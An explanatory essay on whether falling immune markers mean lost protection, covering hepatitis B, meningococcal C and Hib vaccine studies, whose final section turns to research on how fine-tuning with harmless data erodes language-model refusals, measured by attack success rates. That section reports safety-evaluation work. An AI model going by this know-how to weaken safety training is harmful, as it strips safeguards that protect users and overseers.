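People quote the adult study most often as evidence of lasting memory. Of the 101 people in the main analysis, 90.1% still had antibody levels of at least 10 mIU/mL before the challenge. By day 7, 84.2% had an anamnestic response, and by day 30 all of them did. The geometric mean antibody level, which limits the influence of a few very high readings, rose from 185 mIU/mL to 3,840 after a week and 48,999 after a month. Memory B cells specific to the vaccine protein were scarce in the blood at the start and 16 times as common seven days later.

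These numbers are weaker evidence about the nurse than they appear, because nine out of ten participants had never lost their antibody. Only ten people started below 10 mIU/mL. Seven of them responded by day 7 and all ten by day 30, but with so few people the true day-30 rate could be as low as 69%. Their average antibody level at day 30 was about 1,500 mIU/mL, which is 150 times the threshold but far below the 72,000 in the rest of the group. Most participants were women working in health care, who tend to respond well to this vaccine, and no participant had a record of how strongly they had first responded. GSK makes the vaccine and employed five of the eight researchers. These limits don't cast doubt on the result, but they mean the 100% figure shouldn't be generalized to everyone who has lost their antibody.

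The Alaskan data are more useful for that purpose. The share of people with antibody levels of at least 10 mIU/mL fell from 81% after 5 years to 74% after 7, 66% after 15, 60% after 22, 51% after 30 and 47% after 35. At the 22-year visit, 77% of those who took a further dose reached 10 mIU/mL within two weeks and 81% by day 60, so most of the response came early, as expected of a memory response. At the 35-year visit, 28 of 38 people responded to a further dose.

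*Protection and antibody levels 35 years after primary series with hepatitis B vaccine* (2022) combines the two 35-year results to estimate that 86% of people still had protection. The estimate adds the 47.3% who had enough antibody to the 73.7% of the remaining 52.7% who would be expected to respond to the dose. It assumes that the 21 people with low antibody who did not take the dose would have responded as often as those who did. It also counts a response to the vaccine as protection, but whether a response shows protection is still in question.

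A challenge dose also affects later tests of the same person. In the Alaskan study, the effect of the original course alone could no longer be measured in anyone boosted at the 22- or 30-year visit, so the researchers left those people out of the later visit. Selection also meant that the people tested earlier but not boosted were mostly those with more antibody. Bruce therefore takes the main figures from 112 people who had skipped both visits.

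Papadopoli, De Sarro and colleagues tested 1,374 Italian students of medicine and other health professions (*Is There Any Opportunity to Provide an HBV Vaccine Booster Dose*, 2020). van der Sande, Waight and colleagues followed up children from a very large vaccination trial in The Gambia (*Long-Term Protection against HBV Chronic Carriage of Gambian Adolescents Vaccinated in Infancy*, 2007). In the table, a response means an antibody level of at least 10 mIU/mL.

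| Study | Age at vaccination | Years since | Still at or above 10 mIU/mL | Response among those below 10 | Blood taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunskole Hummel and colleagues, Germany | Early childhood | 10–15 | 66% | 19 of 23 | Day 28 |
| van der Sande and colleagues, The Gambia | Infancy | 15 | 34% | 107 of 114 | Day 14 |
| Papadopoli and colleagues, Italy | Mostly infancy or adolescence | About 19 | 65% | 213 of 231 | Week 4 |
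| Van Damme and colleagues, Belgium and Canada | Adulthood | 20–30 | 90% | 10 of 10 | Day 30 |
| Bruce, Alaska | Six months or older | 35 | 47% | 28 of 38 | Day 30 |

The share of people above the threshold ranges from a third to nine tenths, while the response rate among those below it varies much less. The Gambian teenagers had the least antibody of any group, yet 94% of those without detectable antibody responded within two weeks. A 2025 meta-analysis of 91 studies of people vaccinated as children or adolescents found similar averages. After a median of about ten years, 63% still counted as immune by their antibody level, and about 90% had an anamnestic response to a further dose. The odds of a response were about twice as high in studies run in clinics as in those run in the community, which suggests that the results depend partly on who turns up for testing.

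### Infections in vaccinated people

A challenge dose measures the response to vaccine, but to find out whether people are protected against the virus, researchers need to look for infections. Hepatitis B infections are unusually easy to check for. The vaccine contains only a protein from the virus's surface, so antibody against the virus's inner core appears only in people who have been infected. Core antibody usually lasts for life, so one blood sample can reveal an infection that the person never noticed. If the surface protein itself is still circulating many months after infection, the infection has become chronic, the kind that leads to cirrhosis and liver cancer.

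The Gambian study is especially useful because it compares vaccinated children with unvaccinated people of nearly the same age. Between 1986 and 1990, vaccination centres there introduced the vaccine in random order, and about 60,000 infants received it while about 60,000 did not. Fifteen years later, 87 of 492 fully vaccinated children had core antibody, compared with 226 of 424 unvaccinated ones. Two of the vaccinated children were chronic carriers, compared with 51 of the 420 unvaccinated children whose status the researchers could determine. At that age, the vaccine's efficacy was 67% against infection and 96.6% against chronic carriage, although two thirds of the vaccinated children no longer had detectable antibody.

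Those two percentages measure different things, and the antibody level is informative about only one of them. Earlier research that van der Sande and colleagues cite found a much higher risk of infection among seven-year-olds whose antibody had been undetectable in the preceding year. So a fallen marker did mean weaker protection against infection. This fits Brunskole Hummel and colleagues' account, in which antibody prevents infection and memory prevents disease once antibody has gone. A nurse with no antibody but good immune memory might well catch the virus and clear it without knowing.

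Protection against infection also wears off faster than protection against carriage. In two Gambian villages, vaccine efficacy against infection was 92% at ages 10 to 14, 81% at 15 to 19 and 71% at 20 to 24. Efficacy against carriage in the same age groups was 98%, 96% and 91%. The researchers had to compare these people with unvaccinated villagers from earlier years, so changes in how much virus was circulating could explain part of the trend.

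In *Evidence of protection against clinical and chronic hepatitis B infection* (2011), Poovorawan, Chongsrisawat and colleagues in Bangkok vaccinated 222 newborns, many of them the children of infected mothers, and took blood almost every year for twenty years. They identified 24 people with signs of a possible infection. Eleven of these developed core antibody together with a sharp rise in surface antibody, as expected in an anamnestic (memory) response to the virus itself. One of them had responded weakly to the original vaccine and had no detectable antibody from the age of 13, but surface antibody rose sharply after exposure to the virus at 17. Nobody in the study fell ill, and the only chronic carriers were two babies who were infected around birth and had never responded to the vaccine.

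That teenager's case is the closest in the literature to the nurse's situation with a real virus instead of a challenge dose. The other cases are less clear. Three people developed core antibody without a rise in surface antibody, and in ten the signs of infection may have come from false positives or contaminated samples. About half of the original children had left the study by the end, and 100 had received a booster at age five.

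### Why "no chronic cases" proves less than it seems to

Similarly, 27 vaccinated people in Alaska developed core antibody over 35 years, but none had clinical hepatitis or became carriers. Memory may not be the reason none became carriers, because the chance that an infection turns chronic depends strongly on age. *A booster hepatitis B vaccine for children with maternal HBsAg positivity* gives that chance as about 90% in newborns, 25% to 30% in children under five, and 2% to 5% in anyone older. If all 27 Alaskans had been over five when infected and had had no protection, we would expect about one chronic case. At a risk of 5% each, the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁷, or roughly one in four.

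The same consideration affects the Gambian figure of 96.6%. Among children who had been infected, about 23% of the unvaccinated and about 2% of the vaccinated were carriers. Part of that difference may be due to memory, but part is probably due to timing. The vaccine prevented infection in the first few years of life, when it is most likely to lead to carriage, and some vaccinated children were then infected at an age when most people clear the virus unaided. Carriage at fifteen reflects everything that has happened since birth, including the years when antibody was still high.

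Liver cancer takes decades to develop, so its rate reflects infections accumulated over an even longer period. *Vaccination Strategies Against Hepatic Diseases* describes a randomised trial that followed 82,866 people from infancy for 37 years. Those vaccinated as newborns had a 72% lower rate of liver cancer than the controls. This result strongly supports vaccinating newborns, but it provides almost no evidence about whether immune memory would protect them if they were first exposed to the virus at thirty.

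A better test of memory would compare illness, as well as carriage, between vaccinated people who have lost their antibody and unvaccinated people exposed to the virus at the same age. The Thai study looked at illness, recording symptoms every year and liver enzymes in the last four years, but it had no unvaccinated group.

### Populations that lose the response

In some groups, a further dose no longer brings antibody back reliably. Jilg's examples all come from Asia and the Pacific and involve people vaccinated as newborns. In a Micronesian group tested after 18 years, 7% still had antibody at or above 10 mIU/mL, and 39 of 90 (43%) responded to another dose within two weeks. Their original vaccine doses had been small, at 5, 2.5 and 2.5 micrograms. In a Chinese group tested after 15 to 18 years, 393 of 551 (71%) had responded by day 28. In another, tested after 24 years, 87% of those who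 still had antibody at age five responded by day 28, compared with 80% of those who did not.

Brunskole Hummel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 40% of people who had lost their antibody twenty years after infant vaccination did not respond to a booster, whereas all of the Belgian and Canadian adults did. Jilg links the lack of response to vaccination at birth and to low doses. A newborn's immune system is immature, and a weak first response probably leaves fewer memory cells as well as less antibody.

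It is harder to say how often these people later catch hepatitis B. *Downregulated Expression of the IL7R and BACH2 Genes* reports that some people in China who had antibody after vaccination at birth later became persistently infected, and that other researchers have found carriage rising with age in populations vaccinated at birth. *Seroconversion of hepatitis B surface antigen* describes declines in antibody and vaccine effectiveness in Long An County, in southern China, where 16.9% of people aged 1 to 60 once carried the virus. Such cases are uncommon, but they show that not everyone who once responded to the vaccine is protected for life.

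Yet counting people with low antibody levels is a poor way to estimate how many are at risk. *Immune Response and Modeled Duration of Protection* screened 2,988 students at three Chinese universities. Only 36% had surface antibody, and 63% had no marker of vaccination or infection, which the researchers interpreted as high susceptibility. Only 0.33% carried the virus. Many of the 63% may have immune memory that nobody tested. The researchers gave 160 of them a triple-strength dose but didn't take blood again until a month later, so the results can't show how many were responding from memory and how many were responding for the first time.

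### From a response to a vaccine to protection against a virus

In the *Update on the Recommended Use of Hepatitis B Vaccine*, the Canadian government's vaccine advisers treat an anamnestic response to a challenge dose as a reliable measure of immune memory and as a correlate of protection in previously vaccinated people. The response does seem to be a reliable measure of memory if the sample is taken soon enough after the dose. Treating it as a correlate of protection needs more support, because a challenge dose differs from an infection in several ways.

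The dose used in the adult study delivered 20 micrograms of purified surface protein into a muscle at once, with an aluminium salt that strengthens the response. An infection may begin with a small amount of virus, which multiplies in the liver and can be well established before enough surface protein is circulating to activate many memory cells. The inference is still reasonable for hepatitis B because symptoms typically take about three months to appear, while a recall response peaks in two weeks. Even if the virus took a few weeks to trigger that response, antibody would usually arrive in time to prevent illness. Van der Sande and colleagues point out that a person could still pass the virus on during the delay. The same memory might be useless against pathogens that cause disease within days.

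A failed challenge is also ambiguous, because the person may have lost their memory cells or never formed any. In the Italian study, 18 of 231 students did not reach 10 mIU/mL after one dose. Of these, all 14 who completed a second full course and had a follow-up test responded. Papadopoli and colleagues conclude that these students had probably responded as children and since lost their immune memory. That is plausible, but the second course shows only that they could respond as adults.

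In the same study, the estimated share of people who had lost immune memory 18 to 20 years after vaccination depends on how the ambiguous cases are counted. If only the students who failed to reach 10 had lost it, the share is 2.8%. Another fifth of those tested had levels between 10 and 100 after four weeks, which might be a weak recall or a first response. Including all of them raises the share to 9.6%. The researchers say an additional sample at 7 to 10 days could have narrowed that range considerably.

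Brief exposure to the virus can also raise antibody levels, as a booster dose would. In Thailand, roughly one person in ten per decade had a jump in antibody without a vaccine dose or any sign of infection. In Iran, *Prevalence of Hepatitis B Virus Seromarkers in Young Adults Vaccinated at Birth* found high antibody levels in 19% of people after twenty years and attributed this to such exposure. Lasting immunity in these places may be partly due to repeated contact with the virus, so it can't be assumed in a nurse who has worked for fifteen years without being exposed.

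Researchers can avoid natural boosting by studying people where hepatitis B is rare, but then they learn little about whether those people are protected against infection. Only about 0.6% to 0.8% of people in Belgium and Canada carry the virus, so the antibody that Van Damme and colleagues measured there almost certainly dates from the original vaccine. For the same reason, hardly anyone in the study will have been exposed to the virus. *The Impact of Smoking on Long-Term Protection Following Hepatitis B Vaccination* (Fonzo, Palmisano and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,133 healthcare students in Padua about twenty years after vaccination. More than half had antibody levels below 10 mIU/mL, and none had core antibody, the sign of a past or current infection. This could mean that immune memory protected the students or that they never encountered the virus.

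National case counts are a partial check on whether protection lasts after antibody falls. Italy recorded 212 acute cases of hepatitis B in 2018, according to Papadopoli and colleagues. Sixteen were in vaccinated people, five of whom had apparently received the full course on schedule. Millions of Italians have been vaccinated since 1991, and perhaps half of the younger ones have antibody levels below the threshold. If low antibody meant no protection against illness, we would expect more than five such cases, although young Italians are also less likely to be exposed because few people around them are infected.

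Each of these three pieces of evidence has a gap that another partly fills. The Thai teenager's case shows that immune memory can respond to the real virus, the Gambian comparison shows that vaccinated people rarely become carriers, and the challenge trials show that the ability to respond is common in healthy people with little antibody.

### Who should have a booster

Advisory groups do not recommend routine boosters for healthy people who have completed the vaccine course. According to *Hepatitis B Vaccines*, their reason is that people who once reached 10 mIU/mL have had complete protection against acute disease and chronic infection in efficacy studies lasting up to thirty years, even after their antibody fell below that level. "Complete" is a little strong given the Chinese and Italian cases, but the policy requires only that serious infections be too rare to make mass revaccination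 worthwhile.

Some specialists would still offer a dose to people vaccinated as infants. Jilg suggests giving it at around age 12 to 14, before the risk of sexual transmission begins and while most people still have memory to boost. Papadopoli and colleagues also argue for giving a dose before antibody becomes undetectable. In their study, 11.2% of students with no detectable antibody did not respond to a dose, compared with 2.3% of those with low but detectable levels. They call for a cost-effectiveness analysis first.

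People on dialysis and some people with weakened immune systems may need regular check-ups, and higher-dose boosters whenever their antibody level falls below 10 mIU/mL, according to *Key Challenges in Screening Blood Donors for Hepatitis B Virus*. Doctors can't count on immune memory to respond quickly enough in these patients, so they try to keep antibody in the blood at all times. A dialysis patient with a level of 8 mIU/mL may therefore need a booster when a healthy adult with the same level may not.

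The nurse is healthy but may be exposed to infected blood at work, so the next step depends on the records. If a test soon after the original course found at least 10 mIU/mL, the usual advice is to do nothing further. If nobody tested then, the nurse can follow the procedure that Papadopoli and colleagues took from the CDC: get one dose, retest about a month later, and complete a second full course if the level is still below 10.

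## When immune memory is too slow to protect

Hepatitis B develops slowly enough for memory cells to respond in time to prevent illness, but some bacteria cause severe disease within hours. A person who has lost their antibodies against such bacteria can fall ill despite having working memory cells.

### The timing condition

Memory alone prevents a particular harm only if

t_trigger + t_recall < t_harm

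Here t_trigger is the time from exposure until memory cells meet enough of the pathogen to respond, t_recall is the further time they need to produce enough antibody, and t_harm is the time from exposure to the harm.

For illness from hepatitis B, t_harm is about 90 days and t_recall is at most 14, which leaves around eleven weeks for the trigger. *Different Long-Term Duration of Seroprotection against Neisseria meningitidis in Adolescents and Middle-Aged* (Ohm, van Rooijen and colleagues, 2020) reports that invasive disease from the meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood poisoning, can appear within hours of exposure, whereas a memory response can take up to five days. A memory response would be too late even if the trigger were instant and the response took only two days.

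Many people, though, carry meningococci in the nose and throat for months without falling ill, and carriage can itself build immunity. Someone who carries the bacterium for several weeks before it reaches the blood may therefore have time for a memory response. The danger is greatest for people whose blood it invades soon after they acquire it.

### British infants and the meningococcal C vaccine

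In 1999 the UK became the first country to introduce a vaccine that links sugars from the coat of group C meningococci to a protein so that infants can respond to them. Babies received doses at two, three and four months, and older children up to 18 received catch-up doses. The disease was too rare for an efficacy trial, so regulators had licensed the vaccine on antibody responses alone. Public health researchers then had to work out how well it protected people from the cases that occurred after its introduction.

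They used the screening method, which compares the share of patients who were vaccinated with the share of the whole population who were:

VE = 1 − [PCV × (1 − PPV)] / [(1 − PCV) × PPV]

*Serogroup C Neisseria meningitidis disease epidemiology, seroprevalence, vaccine effectiveness and waning immunity* (Findlow, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports 61 cases among English children who should have had the infant course. Of these children, 51 were vaccinated, so the odds of vaccination among the cases were 5.1. Vaccine coverage in the population was 95.9%, which gives odds of about 23. Overall effectiveness, calculated as one minus the ratio of these odds, was 78%.

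Effectiveness changed greatly over the period covered by that average. *Effectiveness of meningococcal serogroup C conjugate vaccine 4 years after introduction* (Trotter, Andrews and colleagues, 2004) first reported that effectiveness in these infants fell to low levels after only one year. The table gives its estimates and later ones, as compiled in *Systematic literature review of the impact and effectiveness of monovalent meningococcal C* (Tin Tin Htar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), along with those of Findlow and colleagues. All are for three doses in infancy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

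| Cases counted | Effectiveness within a year | Effectiveness after a year |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2000–2004 | 93% (67 to 99) | −81% (−7,430 to 71) |
| England, 2000–2009 | 97% (91 to 99) | 68% (−63 to 90) |
| England, 2000–2016 | 94% (80 to 98) | 44% (−182 to 82) |
| Spain, 2001–2013 | 98% (95 to 99) | 81% (67 to 90) |

The interval around the −81% estimate is so wide that the true effectiveness could have been 70%, so the estimate does not mean that the vaccine made children more vulnerable. Because nearly every child was vaccinated, the estimates depend on a few unvaccinated patients, and the English data up to 2016 included only ten. Still, effectiveness was lower after the first year in all four rows, and a test for decline over time in the longest English series gave a p-value of 0.009. The Spanish estimate is the most precise and suggests a smaller loss. Protection therefore almost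 certainly fell, but probably not to zero.

Children vaccinated at school age did much better. A single dose given between the ages of 5 and 18 was still 95% effective (76 to 99) at least eight years later.

### Evidence that memory was present

A loss of memory cells could explain the fall in effectiveness. Khatami, Clutterbuck and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evaluation of the Induction of Immune Memory following Infant Immunisation with Serogroup*. They randomly assigned British babies to receive one or two early doses of meningococcal C vaccine, or none. Most of the hepatitis B challenge studies lacked this kind of control group. Every child then had a dose at 12 months, and the researchers counted how many memory B cells in the children's blood were specific to the bacterium.

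Six days after that dose, such cells made up a median of 0.12% of the relevant memory B cells in children who had received early doses, and none in the others. A cut-off on the cell count correctly identified 86% of the first group and 89% of the second, although the researchers chose it by eye from the same data. A month after the dose, the two groups looked nearly the same, at 0.08% and 0.07%.

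So children still had memory about eight months after their infant doses, shortly before the age at which effectiveness fell. But the researchers looked for the response at six days, and a child with meningococci in the blood could die sooner than that.

Older children also seem to keep the ability to respond. Stoof, van der Klis and colleagues (2014), in *Timing of an Adolescent Booster after Single Primary Meningococcal Serogroup C Conjugate*, gave a booster to 268 Dutch children who had received one dose about nine years earlier. Before the booster, only 19% of the 10-year-olds had antibody above the protective threshold. A month later everyone tested did, and the 10-year-olds' average level had risen from 4 to more than 31,000. This is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because the study had no never-vaccinated controls and took no blood sample in the first week.

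Counting memory cells before a booster doesn't help much in predicting the antibody response either. *Different Dynamics for IgG and IgA Memory B Cells in Adolescents following* (Stoof, Buisman and colleagues, 2015) found very few of the relevant cells in the blood of a subset of these children before the booster. The number of cells that make IgG, the main class of antibody in the blood, did not predict how much IgG a child produced afterwards.

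### Children who had memory and still got Hib disease

Evidence from the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib) is more direct, because researchers have measured memory responses in vaccinated children who fell ill. Hib can cause meningitis and a swelling in the throat that blocks breathing. *Clinical and immunological risk factors associated with haemophilus influenzae type b conjugate* (Heath, Booy and colleagues, 2000) describes true vaccine failures as rare. *Haemophilus influenzae serotype b conjugate vaccine failure in twelve countries with established* (Ladhani, Heath and colleagues, 2010) still reports 423 between 1996 and 2001. It counts only children who fell ill at least a week after two or more doses in infancy, or at least two weeks after one dose given past the first birthday.

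Doctors in the UK and Ireland compared blood from 93 children who had caught invasive Hib disease despite three doses of Hib vaccine in infancy with blood from 92 unvaccinated Australian children who had had the same disease. Among those with meningitis, the vaccinated children produced more antibody after the infection, as one would expect if the vaccine had left memory cells behind. The size of the difference is uncertain because the controls came from another country and mostly an earlier period. But if this interpretation is right, the vaccinated children got meningitis even though they had immune memory and it responded to the bacterium itself.

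Immune memory may have been poor as well as slow in the children for whom the Hib vaccine failed. Their antibody bound the bacterium less tightly than that of healthy children, even after infection had raised their antibody levels. Plotkin lists tight binding as a condition for protection against Hib, so faster memory cells might not have saved every one of these children. Whether their memory was poor or only slow, a strong rise in antibody after exposure did not show that a child had been protected.

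About a decade after the UK introduced the Hib vaccine, vaccine failures became more common. Klein Klouwenberg and Bont (2008) give two explanations in *Neonatal and Infantile Immune Responses to Encapsulated Bacteria and Conjugate Vaccines*. One is that children's antibody levels fell after the infant doses. The vaccine's success made this worse, because fewer people carried Hib and so fewer children had their antibody boosted by natural exposure. The other is that some combination vaccines produced a weaker response to the Hib component. Both explanations concern how much antibody children had before they met the bacterium.

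### What a bactericidal titre of 8 means

The usual marker for meningococci is the titre from the killing test described earlier. A titre of 8 means that serum diluted to one part in eight still kills at least half the bacteria, usually within an hour.

Two thresholds are common because laboratories use complement, the blood proteins that antibody recruits, from two sources. *Conjugate Meningococcal Vaccines Development* traces the threshold of 1:4 with human complement to studies of US military recruits. The threshold of 1:8 with baby rabbit complement is based on British data, first a comparison of antibody levels and disease rates across age groups and later a check against the vaccine's measured effectiveness. Rabbit complement generally gives higher readings, so a result of 1:8 is not equivalent in the two tests. Some researchers also report a stricter rabbit threshold of 1:128 because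 it is uncertain how well people with results between 1:8 and 1:128 are protected.

The killing test measures the defence that has to be working when meningococci enter the blood, whereas the hepatitis B threshold shows whether a person responded to the vaccine. If the titre in the killing test has fallen below its threshold, anything else the vaccine left behind is unlikely to act quickly enough, so the person has probably lost much of their protection.

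Most people with low titres who pick up the meningococcal bacterium do not become ill. Wing, Smart and colleagues (2012), in *Correlation of Group C Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine Response with B- and T-Lymphocyte*, studied 11 students whose titres had dropped below 8 within a year of vaccination. These students' B and T cells worked as well in general tests as those of students with high titres. In earlier work, the same group had found a T-cell defect in vaccinated patients who developed meningococcal disease. They suggest that a low titre may be necessary for disease but not sufficient, and that weak T-cell help is an additional risk. This explanation is only plausible, because the study included so few students and did not test cells specific to the bacterium.

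In England in 2009, about 56% of people from the age groups offered the vaccine at school had titres of 8 or more. The vaccine could hardly have been 95% effective in these groups if everyone below that threshold had been unprotected. The blood samples were anonymous, so some came from people who had never been vaccinated, but they seem too few to explain the gap. Some people with titres below 8 must have been protected, perhaps by a little remaining antibody or by a memory response during carriage. A low titre therefore seems a more reliable warning in a child vaccinated only as a baby than in someone vaccinated at twelve.

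### How herd protection hid the loss

Findlow and colleagues tested stored blood from 2014 and found that only 75 of 299 children aged 1 to 14 had a protective titre against meningococcal C disease. Case numbers alone would not have revealed this problem, since cases in England had fallen from 883 in 1998/99 to 13 in 2008/09.

This is because the vaccine also stops people from carrying the bacterium. Teenagers carry it most often, and carriage among 15- to 19-year-olds fell by 66% within a year of the campaign. Young children with little antibody then rarely met anyone who could infect them. Even people aged 45 and over, who were never offered the vaccine, had 86% fewer cases in 2015/16 than before the campaign.

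Case counts can stay low while vaccine effectiveness falls. In a simple model, the rate of disease is a person's exposure to the bacterium multiplied by the chance that exposure makes them ill. Suppose exposure falls to a twentieth of its old level, while 60% of vaccinated children become fully susceptible again and the rest stay protected. The rate among vaccinated children is then 0.05 × 0.6, or 3% of what it was before the vaccine, even though most of them have lost their own protection.

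Effectiveness compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If both groups have the same exposure, it cancels out:

VE = 1 − (e × s_vaccinated) / (e × s_unvaccinated) = 1 − s_vaccinated / s_unvaccinated

This is why the English researchers could detect the loss when the disease had almost vanished, and also why they had so few cases.

The Netherlands had too few cases even for that. In *Is a single dose of meningococcal serogroup C conjugate vaccine sufficient for...*, Kaaijk, van der Ende and colleagues (2012) found titres of 8 or more in 93% of children aged 15 to 24 months, soon after their single dose, but in only 30% of three- and four-year-olds. No vaccinated person with a healthy immune system had caught the disease. In hepatitis B, the same pattern of low antibody and hardly any illness is often taken as evidence of memory. Kaaijk and colleagues think herd protection is the most likely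 reason here, though they do not rule out that the children were protected despite their low titres. Given what happened in England, herd protection seems much the better explanation.

### Later doses

British health officials responded in 2006 by replacing one of the three infant doses with a booster at 12 months. The booster raised antibody levels, but again not for long. Among children born in 2006 to 2008, who were offered this schedule, 32% had a protective titre in 2009 and 19% in 2014. In 2015, three English primary schools each had two cases, and all six children had received the full infant course and the booster.

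In 2013 the UK added a dose at 13 to 15 years and removed another infant dose. Teenagers are a good group to vaccinate because they spread the bacterium and their antibody lasts. In the Dutch booster trial, average titres fell 16-fold over the following year in 10-year-olds but only 8-fold in 15-year-olds. Ohm and colleagues tested adolescents five years after a later dose, and 94% were still above the threshold for group C, compared with 32% of middle-aged adults who had never had a meningococcal vaccine before. From the rate of decline, they estimated that the typical adolescent would stay above the threshold for 32 years and the typical adult for about four. The 32-year estimate is extrapolated from five years of data, so it is only a rough indication that adolescents' antibody lasts a long time.

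By 2016 the UK had dropped the last group C dose in early infancy, leaving one at 12 months and one in the teens. Babies under one would depend on older people not carrying the bacterium. This is a reasonable use of a limited number of injections, but it makes babies' protection depend more on teenagers getting vaccinated. Tin Tin Htar and colleagues, most of whom worked for Pfizer, a maker of meningococcal vaccines, report that UK cases rose from 33 in 2012/13 to 64 in 2017/18. They suspect the greater reliance on herd protection but say the cause is not fully clear.

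### One marker and two outcomes

Whether immune memory acts in time also depends on which harm the vaccine is meant to prevent. In the months after a COVID-19 vaccine dose, neutralising antibody, which stops the virus entering cells, falls and vaccinated people become easier to infect, but protection against severe disease lasts longer. Infection begins within days of exposure, often before memory cells can do much, whereas severe disease usually develops later, which gives memory B and T cells time to act. Timing may not be the whole reason, because a small amount of remaining antibody could also be enough to prevent severe disease but not infection.

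The relevant marker can change, as can the level needed. Plotkin writes that after smallpox vaccination, antibody and protection against death lasted almost indefinitely, but people became susceptible to mild disease once certain T cells had faded. Antibody is a useful marker of protection against catching chickenpox but a poor one for shingles, which the same virus causes when it reactivates later in life. Shingles occurs when T-cell immunity weakens while antibody remains.

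To interpret a fallen marker, we therefore need to know how quickly the threat acts and which outcome matters. In a healthy nurse who once responded to the hepatitis B vaccine, an antibody level below 10 mIU/mL is weak evidence of a risk of liver disease and stronger evidence of a risk of infection. A low titre of bacteria-killing antibodies against meningococci would be more worrying, even if the nurse's memory cells were working normally. Speed and outcome also matter when interpreting a fallen marker in a language model, which can produce a harmful answer in seconds.

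## What a falling refusal rate shows after fine-tuning

If a language model's first answer gives a user the harmful help they asked for, no slower response follows to limit the damage. A fall in refusals therefore looks more serious than a fall in hepatitis B antibody, but some falls reflect only changes in wording, broken text or mistakes by the judge.

### Measuring an attack success rate

Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as

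ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) × Σ 1[the judge marks the answer to x unsafe]

As before, θ is the model's weights, and H is the set of |H| test requests x. The term in brackets is 1 if the judge marks the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Testers first choose the requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 300, 30 in each of ten categories of harm. Testers then fix the generation settings, most importantly temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while higher temperatures let it pick less likely ones. The paper uses the equivalent of temperature 0 and stops each answer after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

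The simplest judge is a list of phrases. In the same paper, an answer counts as a successful attack if it contains none of about 30 phrases such as "I cannot". The alternative is a second language model that classifies the answer based on both the request and the answer. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

If 45 of 300 answers count as successful attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. The random choice of requests alone gives this figure a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

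### A hundred harmless examples

The rise from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took only 25 updates to the weights, as the researchers went through the 100 harmless examples five times in batches of 20. They also gave two versions of the model extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, in which explicit refusals followed harmful requests. Both versions scored a perfect 0% before fine-tuning.

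The table gives the ASR after two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices of rank r, and α scales the correction. Because r is small, the correction can change the model in only a few directions at once.

| Version of the model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
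|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Extra training on 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Extra training on about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The two versions with extra safety training had the same score at the start but were 26 points apart after fine-tuning on 100 examples. A high first reading of hepatitis B antibody shows a wide margin above the threshold, but the attack success rate can't go below zero, so two models with perfect scores may have very different margins of safety.

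The early collapse also occurred with another model and another dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, and 100 examples from a different harmless dataset raised Llama's to 66.9%. One method for choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training still produced an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random sample. All the models were of moderate size, and nearly all the testing was in English.

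A model that has become worse at everything might also refuse less, and full fine-tuning with these settings damaged a good deal besides refusal. In a copy of Llama first trained on science questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after the 100 examples, a far smaller change than the one in refusal. But in the original model, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

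The LoRA results are more informative. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the original model still scored 65.3% on MMLU but gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. This is strong evidence that refusal can fail in a model that otherwise works.

### Milder damage in other experiments

Other researchers have found much less harm from harmless data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Llama model with LoRA on 1,000 ordinary instructions and measured an ASR of 4% afterwards. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose their training settings by how well the model learned its new task, as a developer would. Their best Llama-3.1-8B model for school maths problems gave harmful answers to 6.9% of test requests, up from 5.1%.

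LoRA doesn't guarantee such mild results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, training a small Llama model and a Mistral model with about 14,600 harmless examples. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. As a control, they trained the Llama model on the same questions but with answers it had written itself. Harmfulness then rose only slightly, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content or style of the answers rather than from training itself.

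Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. Developers who fine-tune through a service like this may therefore get different results from those who download a model and train it themselves.

How the damage develops over time also varies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then often receded. Both of their 8-billion-parameter models usually ended close to where they had started, while one smaller model ended safer than before and the smallest ended less safe. The researchers do not know what causes the recovery. By contrast, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that Qwen3-8B's score on a safety scale fell from about 5 to 4 early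 in training and then dropped below 1.

Immunologists have established a usual curve for the decline of antibody levels, but nobody has established one for the loss of refusal during fine-tuning. A test halfway through fine-tuning is a poor guide to how the model will behave at the end.

### Safe answers with no refusal in them

A phrase list misses refusals that use other words. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase list with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers (about 11%). Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and rated the other 736 unsafe although they contained one.

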